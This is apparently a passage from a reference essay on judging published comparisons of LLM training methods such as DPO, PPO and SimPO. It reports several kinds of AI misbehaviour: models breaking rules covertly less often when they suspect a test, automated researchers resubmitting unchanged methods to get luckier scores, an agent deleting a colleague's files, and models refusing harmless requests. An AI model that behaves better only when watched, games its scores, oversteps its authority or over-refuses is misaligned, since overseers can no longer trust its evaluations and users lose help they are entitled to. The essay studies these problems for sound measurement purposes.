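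Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a plain pretrained model. Oat-Zero raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5 Math 7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, still below the 82.9% scored by Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating the instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of six tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that SFT on worked solutions from stronger models gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. The comparison is more between training recipes than between algorithms, because the SFT models had a stronger model to imitate.

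Low baseline scores are another reason published gains shrink. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They found no improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the untrained models that were much too low.

### Refusals and averages

Which alignment method wins can depend on what is measured. A common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A model can get a low rate by refusing nearly everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

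*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports both rates and also their average. These invented results show what the average can hide.

| | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| After training | 5% | 35% | 20% |

An average of safety and usefulness scores can stay the same even when training makes a model much safer and much less useful. Similarly, PPO had higher overall averages in Ivison and colleagues' experiments despite its losses in truthfulness.

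Chen and colleagues use a score that prevents part of this problem. For each benchmark they calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one the training has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

They then take the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions for $n$ benchmarks and takes the $n$-th root. If a method closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. This penalizes failures only on the benchmarks in the calculation, so a method could still do harm that none of them measures.

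Refusal scores don't measure some outcomes. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a colleague's files. It complied with a harmless request, so a refusal score doesn't count this as a failure. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that such scores leave out whether the agent stayed within its authority.

Even for refusal alone, the best method may depend on what a developer wants. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ordinary SFT, SFT with written safety reasoning, and ORPO on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small edits to the model. No method achieved all three.

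"Honesty" can also mean different behaviours. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone told it to, and they note that a fix for one may not work for the other. Two papers could therefore rank the same methods differently on deception and both be right.

### Models that recognise a test

Covert rule-breaking is especially hard to measure, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models to avoid covert actions. Such actions became much rarer in tests, but the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers had evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

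An invented case shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model breaks rules covertly in 2% of scenarios that it takes for tests and in 12% of the others. Before training, it suspects a test 20% of the time, and its overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 12\% = 10\%.$$

If training raises the suspicion rate to 70% and changes nothing else, the measured overall rate halves to 5%. But in real use, where the model presumably has less reason to suspect a test, it might behave much as before. A method that made models worse at recognising tests would look less effective than it was.

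A better experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the cues that suggest a test. Comparing only the scenarios where the model doesn't mention a test isn't enough, because the model might suspect one without mentioning it, and the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the sensitivity of a model's outputs to cues that suggest a test, and stresses that this implies nothing about consciousness.

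The rate also depends on what counts as awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately measured how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing and how often it seemed convinced that it was in a safety evaluation. The model didn't often seem convinced. The rate in a paper that counts every mention of a test can't be compared directly with the rate in one that counts only firm beliefs.

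### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, combines several of these safeguards. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that devise training methods for small open models. The target failures were:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
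- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they couldn't train on answers from a stronger model. By the geometric mean, the share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

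Such scores will be too high because each is the best of many attempts, so the held-out tests are better evidence. On a benchmark that the automated researchers never knew about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These beat the untrained model in almost every case. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

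The check for lost abilities was weaker. A method failed only if its 95% interval on a general test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 math problems and scores near 50%, each interval extends about 7 points either way, so a method could lose more than 10 points and still pass.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained models with three seeds. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

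The paper doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and use them to improve their ideas. The automated score for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 scores. Picking the best would raise it by about 2.6 standard deviations of scoring noise if all the methods were equally good. The automated researchers sometimes tried to exploit this. Of the 39 methods that involved cheating, 26 were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score.

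Anthropic's announcement says that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the paper gives 82% for the automated researchers, and its chart shows at least one human idea above 50%. The 20% may be an average of all the human ideas, but a reader could easily mistake it for the best human result.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased over-refusal or evaluation awareness, two problems that a safety score alone would miss. But they used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65% may be too high.

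### Rescoring published models

Many of these disagreements would be easy to settle if researchers released their models' answers. Anyone could then rescore two papers' answers with the same judge, opponent and extraction rules, and compare them question by question. Old answers could also be rescored after a company retires the judge that first scored them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* comes with all 14,882 judge calls, including the raw outputs. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a study of graph learning, recommends marking scores copied from other papers and testing every method on the same items.

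Other questions require the trained models themselves, because researchers need the checkpoints to change the temperature, try new questions or remove cues that suggest the model is being tested. A shared protocol could run the same temperature search for each model, on validation questions kept separate from the test. Using one temperature for every model could favour one of them, just as a shared learning rate can.

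SimPO would be a good first case, because its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger in Meng and colleagues' study than in Gorbatovski and colleagues'. Someone could rescore the Llama models from both studies under one protocol. If the leads became similar, much of the disagreement would have come from measurement, but if they stayed several points apart, the cause would have to be the training, the starting models or chance.

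## Whether a ranking survives a change of model, data or task

Even if two teams measure a lead in the same way, it may hold only for the model and data that produced it. Most developers will use a different model, different data or both. Method X's lead over DPO is useful to them only if it changes little between conditions, or if someone can predict how it changes.

### Gaps that shrink and orders that reverse

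Two methods tested under two conditions are enough to show the problem. These are Li's GSM8K scores for SFT and DPO:

| Model size | SFT | DPO | SFT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 54.36 | 49.08 | 5.28 |
| 7 billion parameters | 76.42 | 83.85 | −7.43 |

The change in SFT's lead measures the interaction between method and size:

$$I = (S_{\mathrm{SFT},7} - S_{\mathrm{DPO},7}) - (S_{\mathrm{SFT},1.5} - S_{\mathrm{DPO},1.5}) = -7.43 - 5.28 = -12.71.$$

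An interaction can also shrink a gap without reversing the order. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 27.04 with SFT and 26.50 with DPO, so SFT's lead fell from 5.28 points to 0.54, an interaction of −4.74. A developer who relies on the earlier ranking gains less from it if the gap shrinks, but ends up with the worse method if the order reverses.

Whether a gap shrinks can depend on the units. Suppose X beats DPO by 60% to 50% on one test and by 95% to 90% on another. X's lead falls from 10 points to 5, but it makes 20% fewer errors than DPO on the first test and 50% fewer on the second. If the ranking reverses, however, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can undo the reversal.

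Showing a reversal also takes more evidence than showing an interaction. If X leads by 10 points in one condition and trails by half a point in the other, the interaction is large, but the second result may be a tie. To show a reversal, X's lead in one condition and its rival's lead in the other must each be larger than chance would explain.

### Five methods at four sizes

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems. These scores count only answers in the prescribed format:

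| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. SFT's score rose by 22 points between 1.5 billion and 7 billion, but it fell from first to last because the other methods gained more. Li calls this a complete inversion, which is nearly right, since nine of the ten pairs among the five methods changed order between those two sizes. The exception was IPO and KTO, with IPO ahead at both.

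SGRPO, a version of GRPO, had the best score at 1.5 billion parameters (58.0%) but isn't in the table. It needed two GPUs per run, and Li didn't train it at the larger sizes, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its lead.

SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence. It rests on one distinct run per method, with a $\beta$ that SimPO's inventors wouldn't recommend. The choice of test questions alone gives the lead a standard error of about 1.4 points if we treat the two scores as independent. SFT trails DPO by 7.4 points, which is too much for the choice of questions to explain.

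Li attributes the reversal to model size. But the training changed as well, because the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA and the main runs at smaller sizes updated all the weights. To separate the two explanations, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA:

| Method at 3B | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 |

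Since LoRA made no detectable difference here, Li thinks it unlikely to explain the reversal at 7 billion parameters. This reasoning depends on LoRA having the same effect at both sizes. Checking that would require full training at 7 billion, which was too much for Li's hardware.

Some of the 3-billion-parameter results are also suspiciously alike. The models trained with SimPO answered 91 of the 1,319 questions correctly both with full training and with LoRA. The SFT model trained with LoRA answered 238 correctly, the same number as the fully trained SFT model before the seed bug was fixed. These matches may be coincidences, but they would also occur if the LoRA setting had never taken effect. Anyone can check by comparing the released answers.

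Training with LoRA at 1.5 billion parameters would be a cheap test. Li's 15 full-training runs at that size, covering five methods with three seeds each, took about five GPU-hours, or $15 at Li's prices. If LoRA left the order unchanged, model size would become a more convincing explanation. If SFT dropped to last place, model size would not be needed to explain the change in ranking.

Li also points to the gains from 3 to 7 billion parameters with LoRA, which were 58 points for SFT and 68 for DPO. But the starting model's score also rose by 65 points, and a rise shared by all the methods can't explain why their ranking changed.

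### Rescoring the 7-billion-parameter models

Much of that 65-point rise comes from formatting, because under the flexible rule, which accepts any answer format, the 3-billion-parameter model started at 62.9% rather than 10.7%. We can estimate the effect of formatting at 7 billion parameters from the gaps Li reports between strict and flexible scores. SFT's strict score was 3.9 points lower than its flexible score, and SimPO's was 4.9 points higher, so the flexible scores should be about $76.4 + 3.9 = 80.3$ for SFT and $85.8 - 4.9 = 80.9$ for SimPO.

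The paper's appendix lists them as 80.29 and 80.97, so the calculation is right apart from rounding. SimPO's lead over SFT drops from 9.4 points to 0.7. The appendix also gives flexible scores for the other methods (those at 1.5 billion come from the runs before the seed fix):

| Method | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
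| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO is last among the preference methods at both sizes, trailing DPO by 6.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.0 at 7 billion. SFT still falls from first at the smaller size to last at the larger, and DPO rises from fourth to first. Six of the ten pairs of methods change order, instead of nine.

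The flexible score isn't always more accurate, though. SimPO's strict score can be higher than its flexible score only if the flexible rule sometimes picks the wrong number from a response that has the right one in the prescribed place. This could happen if the model keeps writing after it has answered. At least 85.8% of SimPO's responses and 85.0% of DPO's were correct under one or both rules, but these are only minimums, so the scores can't show which model solved more problems. It would be better to count a response as correct if either rule finds the right answer, which the released outputs should make possible.

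Li recognises that formatting contributed to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference model encourages well-formatted answers. But of the four, SimPO is the only preference method without a reference model, so its other features could be the reason instead.

The flexible scores also weaken the evidence from the LoRA test. At 3 billion parameters, full training lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO. The SFT and DPO models had learned the prescribed format better but gave far fewer correct answers overall. Full training damaged these models so badly that comparing LoRA with it is a poor guide to what LoRA does at 7 billion parameters.

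### From GSM8K to MATH

At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods (including SGRPO but not IPO) span 19.3 points on GSM8K and 0.54 points on MATH. Li describes the change in ranking as another inversion, since SimPO rises from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, while SGRPO falls from first to fourth.

But a score of about 27% on MATH's 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole range of the methods' scores, and Li tested only one trained model per method. The MATH results are therefore evidence that the gaps nearly vanished, but they don't establish a ranking. Results were similar on three general tests of science questions and common sense, where the methods' averages differed by 0.47 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.71 at 7 billion.

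Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation for the similar scores on general tests is that training on school math problems hardly changed those scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, every method stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model, so the methods could not differ much from each other.

Li changed only the test, not the training data. A developer who plans to train on competition problems needs an experiment where models are trained on such problems with each method. The gaps between methods in that experiment could be as large as they were on GSM8K.

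### Preference training under domain shift

In January 2026, researchers tested how well DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO perform under domain shift, when a model is used on material that differs from its training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with these five preference methods. One task moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and another from engineering questions to cooking questions. The third, a safety task, moved from cybercrime to violence and physical harm.

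GPT-5 nano compared each model's summary with a reference summary. The table gives Llama's win rates. All the preference data came from Reddit, but the SFT data varied.

| Method | Reddit (SFT on Reddit) | News (SFT on Reddit) | Reddit (SFT on both) | News (SFT on both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.2 | 38.3 | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 67.9 | 60.7 |
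| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 60.8 | 57.0 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 58.1 |

Whether the ranking stayed the same from Reddit to news depended on the data used for SFT, an earlier stage of training. When SFT used only Reddit data, PPO was last on Reddit and first on news, and DPO fell from first to fourth. When SFT used both Reddit and news text, only KTO and ORPO changed places, though DPO's lead over GRPO shrank from 19.8 points to 7.8.

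After SFT on Reddit alone, the five methods ranked in the same order in both domains with Olmo, but that order differed from Llama's. ORPO was first on news with Olmo and last with Llama. DPO left Olmo's Reddit score at about 41%, roughly its level before any training, but raised it to 88% when it followed SFT on both domains. The researchers used the same preference-training settings for both models, so some of the difference may be due to tuning.

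After SFT on both domains, DPO had the highest summary score of the five methods in each domain with both models. This supports ranking DPO first among them for this SFT data and these two kinds of summary. The researchers don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table could be chance.

When Llama had trained only on engineering questions, the five methods were within 4 points of each other on cooking questions. This may be because helpfulness transfers well between the two subjects, or because the judge missed the effects of the domain shift, which would make every method look robust to it. The researchers found models answering cooking questions in the style of an engineer, and the judge often rated those answers as helpful.

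Data from the new domain mattered more than the method. When a larger Llama model wrote example summaries of news articles, SFT on those summaries reached 83.4% on news, and DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO reached 78.5% to 83.0%. But the summaries became much more alike, with DPO's score for variety of meaning falling from 0.24 to 0.07.

### Forecasting from early runs

A ranking can also change with the amount of training. Instead of comparing methods at one budget, researchers can fit a curve to each method's performance as compute grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their curve is

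$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of correct answers after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, methods X and Y both start at 0.30 and have a $B$ of 1.5. X has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Y has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

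| GPU-hours | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

A study that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would rank X first, but someone who fitted the curves could see that Y was likely to overtake X.

Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score, and that larger batches had a similar effect.

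To test the forecasts, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. They left out roughly the first 1,500 because early training follows a different pattern. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the run stayed close to the curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

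The form of the curve made a large difference. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data, they estimated the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling at 1.0, meaning every answer correct.

Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the team allows a margin of 0.02. If two methods have estimated ceilings of 0.60 and 0.61, the curves can't show which will end up ahead.

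In these experiments, the effect of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe and the size of the model. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe. Removing this change from the team's final recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the change did help the larger one. Testing the final recipe on the smaller model alone would have suggested that the extra precision was unnecessary.

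Each curve describes one model trained on one dataset. A good forecast for the 8-billion-parameter model at twice the compute is not evidence of which method would win on another model. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curves to held-out problems from the training dataset. With small batches, scores on those problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled. A smooth curve also can't predict a breakdown like the one in their baseline recipe, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

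*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau is usually beyond the reach of most training budgets. It also tests a simpler curve that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both curves fit the existing data almost perfectly, so a good fit can't show which is right. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in math, but varied more in coding and planning.

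The approach doesn't apply directly to DPO, which can't use extra compute to generate new answers. Researchers could instead plot DPO's performance against the number of preference pairs, but they would have to test separately whether early results predict later ones.

### A design for testing transfer

To find out whether a lead transfers, researchers need to vary the model family, the size and the dataset within one study. Three of each make 27 combinations. Nine are enough for a first estimate if every family appears once with each size and once with each dataset:

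| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | Chat | Math | Summaries |
| Family 2 | Math | Summaries | Chat |
| Family 3 | Summaries | Chat | Math |

Each size also appears once with each dataset. In every cell, the researchers would train SFT, DPO and SimPO, either all with LoRA or all with full training, and apply the same scoring rules throughout. They would tune each method separately in each cell. Otherwise a method could seem to work only on small models because its settings suit only those models. With 20 tuning trials and three final seeds per method, the nine cells take 621 runs, while all 27 would take 1,863.

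Let $\ell_{fsd}$ be SimPO's lead over DPO for family $f$, size $s$ and dataset $d$. A simple model is

$$\ell_{fsd} = \delta + a_f + b_s + c_d + u_{fsd} + e_{fsd},$$

where $\delta$ is the average lead and $a_f$, $b_s$ and $c_d$ are the amounts by which the family, size and dataset change it. These are the interactions with the method. The term $u_{fsd}$ covers anything peculiar to one combination, and $e_{fsd}$ is chance, which the repeated seeds help to estimate. Three seeds may be too few. An interaction combines the chance errors of four averages instead of two, so measuring one as precisely as a single lead takes four times as many runs in total.

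A developer could not learn much from the average lead alone. Suppose SimPO leads by an average of 4 points across the nine cells, with a standard deviation of 4 between cells. The 95% interval for the average is 0.9 to 7.1, so SimPO is ahead overall. But if a new condition resembles these nine, the 95% interval for SimPO's lead in it is −5.7 to 13.7, and DPO would win in about one such condition in five.

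The fitted model should do better than that, and the researchers can test this on the 18 unused combinations. To forecast the lead for a combination, the model adds the average leads for its model family, size and dataset, then subtracts twice the overall average. If those three averages are 6, 2 and 1 points and the overall average is 4, the forecast is $6 + 2 + 1 - 8 = 1$ point. The researchers would publish forecasts and intervals for several unused combinations before training on them. Ideally, they would do the same for a fourth model family, for which the model would have no family average to use.

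They should then compare the fitted model's errors with those of two simpler forecasts, a tie and a SimPO lead of 4 points, its overall average. If the fitted model does no better than the tie forecast, developers would have to run their own comparison on the model and data they plan to use.

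## Grading a claim step by step, with PPO against DPO as the main case

A developer who can't run a comparison has to decide how far to trust the published ones. GRADE helps doctors with this decision, but training methods have no accepted equivalent. The procedure below was adapted from GRADE for this reference, and nobody has tested whether two reviewers who applied it to the same papers would reach the same grades. Like GRADE, it requires reviewers to write down their reasons.

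### The procedure

1. State the claim in full: which versions of the two methods, on which models, data and tests, and in which of the four senses of "better".
2. Sort each comparison by how directly it compares the methods, which sets a starting level.
3. Lower the level by one for each serious fault and by two for a very serious one.
4. Check whether independent studies agree. Raise the level by one if they find similar gaps under the claim's conditions, and lower it by one if they find opposite results that the conditions don't explain.
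5. Word the conclusion to match the final level.

| Comparison | Starting level |
|---|---|
| One study trains both methods and tunes them equally | High |
| One study trains both methods but tunes them unequally | Moderate |
| Separate studies share a baseline | Low |
| Separate studies have no link | Very low |

Unlike in GRADE, an indirect comparison never starts above low here, because "DPO" in two papers can mean two quite different baselines.

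Four kinds of fault lower the level:

- **Chance:** nobody measured the variation between training runs, or the gap is no larger than that variation.
- **Measurement:** the judge, the scoring rule or the choice of checkpoint could favour one method.
- **Scope:** the claim covers models, data or tasks that nobody tested.
- **Selection:** researchers picked a result after seeing the test scores, or unfavourable results are probably missing.

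Unequal tuning already lowers the starting level, so it shouldn't count again as a fault. Whether something is a fault also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that one trained model scored higher than another, tuning and retraining don't matter, so even a badly tuned comparison can start at the high level.

| Final level | What it means | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | A better study is unlikely to reverse the order | "X beats DPO under these conditions" |
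| Moderate | The order is probably right, but the size of the gap could change a lot | "X probably beats DPO under these conditions" |
| Low | A better study could easily reverse the order | "X may beat DPO" |
| Very low | The evidence hardly bears on the claim, or it conflicts | "It is unclear whether X beats DPO" |

### The 2023 comparison

"PPO beats DPO" is a good test of the procedure because the paper that introduced DPO reported the opposite. Rafailov and colleagues' most careful comparison had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how much reward each model earned and how far it had moved from the reference model. They tried four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four limits on this distance for PPO. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance.

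DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. Both methods optimise the same penalised objective, and a perfect optimiser with the true reward would earn as much as any policy can at a given distance from the reference model. PPO must therefore have stopped well short of the optimum, so the result doesn't show the best PPO can achieve. The team had normalised the rewards, tuned PPO beyond the standard code and used batches of 1,024 answers, so the shortfall wasn't simply due to carelessness. PPO may need more tuning than they gave it, or it may be hard to optimise even with good settings.

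On Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate was about 4 points higher than PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

Rafailov and colleagues didn't train their own PPO model for dialogue. They tried one that others had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia model. Instead, they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO matched or beat that substitute, which is useful evidence but doesn't count as a comparison with PPO.

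The summary results are direct but lack an equal search for both methods, so their grade starts at moderate. It falls to low for claims about the methods in general use because the training runs were not repeated.

### Xu and colleagues' theorem

Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO did so well in academic tests while products such as ChatGPT used PPO. They start by comparing the sets of policies that each method could produce. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises DPO's loss. The PPO set contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the same preferences and then maximising the penalised reward. According to their theorem, the DPO set contains every policy in the PPO set, plus some that PPO can't reach.

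Their example has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Nobody has rated answer 3.

| Probability | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives answer 1 the probability $a$ and answer 2 the probability $b$, the DPO loss is

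$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right).$$

DPO's loss is lowest when $b$ is 0 and doesn't depend on answer 3, the unrated answer, so it allows a policy that gives that answer 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty becomes infinite when a model uses an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

The example depends on that zero probability. Language models normally give every answer some probability, and Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO can represent any reward assumes that they do. Under this assumption, any policy that DPO's loss allows corresponds to a reward function that fits the preferences equally well. PPO would reach the same policy if its reward model happened to learn that function.

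Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.01 and the others 0.495 each, and the reward model scores answer 2 far below answer 1. If the reward model scores answer 3 only 0.61 higher than answer 1, PPO's best policy also gives answer 3 about 90% of the time. If it scores answers 1 and 3 equally, that policy gives answer 3 about 2% of the time. The KL penalty protects against small errors in the reward model but not larger ones.

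The theorem also doesn't show which solution DPO will find in training. With one adjustable number per answer, training on this pair would raise answer 1's number, lower answer 2's and leave answer 3's unchanged, so answer 3 would lose probability. Real networks share weights between answers, which makes the result harder to predict. In a small artificial test with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise an unrated answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes there, but PPO still learned the best policy. The theorem gives a plausible reason why DPO might fail on unfamiliar answers, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

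### Distribution shift

Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. They started with Llama 2 7B after SFT on a different dataset, Alpaca, so that the model's own answers didn't resemble those in the preference pairs. Separate scoring models judged the results, with helpfulness measured relative to a model released with SafeRLHF.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
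|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT on Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

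In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a learned reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This made DPO as safe as PPO but left it much less helpful.

With the same SFT, PPO did much better than ordinary DPO on both measures. DPO also depended far more than PPO on the earlier training. This difference was more extreme in a test on programming problems, where DPO solved 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started after SFT. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same starting points.

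The main results table compares PPO trained on the full data with DPO trained on data without either kind of pair, which the team had removed. That choice helps DPO on safety and hurts it on helpfulness. An appendix reports that PPO trained without the same pairs was 94.9% safe and scored −8.04 on helpfulness. DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful on that data, although the two methods seem to have started from different SFT models. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only about safety, so PPO often refused to answer. PPO's advantage here depended on the pairs that trained its reward model on helpfulness.

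### The changes that improved PPO

Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO used batches of 64 answers. They then added three techniques. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch so that their average and spread stay constant. Larger batches, 512 by default, make each update less noisy. The third technique slowly updates the reference model toward the model being trained, so that the KL penalty doesn't keep the trained model close to its starting point.

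| Version | Dialogue score, 7B | Introductory programming problems solved, 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |

On dialogue, even basic PPO beat iterative DPO, and the three changes made little difference. On programming, basic PPO was 16 points behind iterative DPO, but adding advantage normalisation alone put it ahead. If the team had tested only basic PPO, they would have reported that DPO was better for code.

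### Results on dialogue and code

The dialogue scores come from a reward model that neither method used in training. Ordinary DPO scored 0.611. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. It preferred PPO on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, and gave inconsistent verdicts on the other 28. PPO's 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is weak evidence alone. Human raters also favored PPO, choosing it 45% of the time and DPO 29%. Their preference for PPO over iterative DPO was smaller, at 38% to 33%.

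For code, the methods trained models using the results of running each program on test cases. The APPS scores below count a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passes. CodeContests allows 1,000 programs per problem, but only ten are submitted to the hidden tests.

| Test | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
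| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS competition, 34B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO in every row, but it did no better than SFT at 7 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO solved nothing on CodeContests and wrote a lot of meaningless code. The starting model had solved 15.2%, so the zero shows that this training run broke the model. It is little evidence of how well DPO would do with settings that didn't break it.

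The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods in all cases is too strong. The SFT result at 7 billion parameters is one exception. Another is that when both methods used the first Llama model, 100.0% of iterative DPO's answers were safe, compared with 98.6% of PPO's.

### How evenly Xu and colleagues tuned the methods

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
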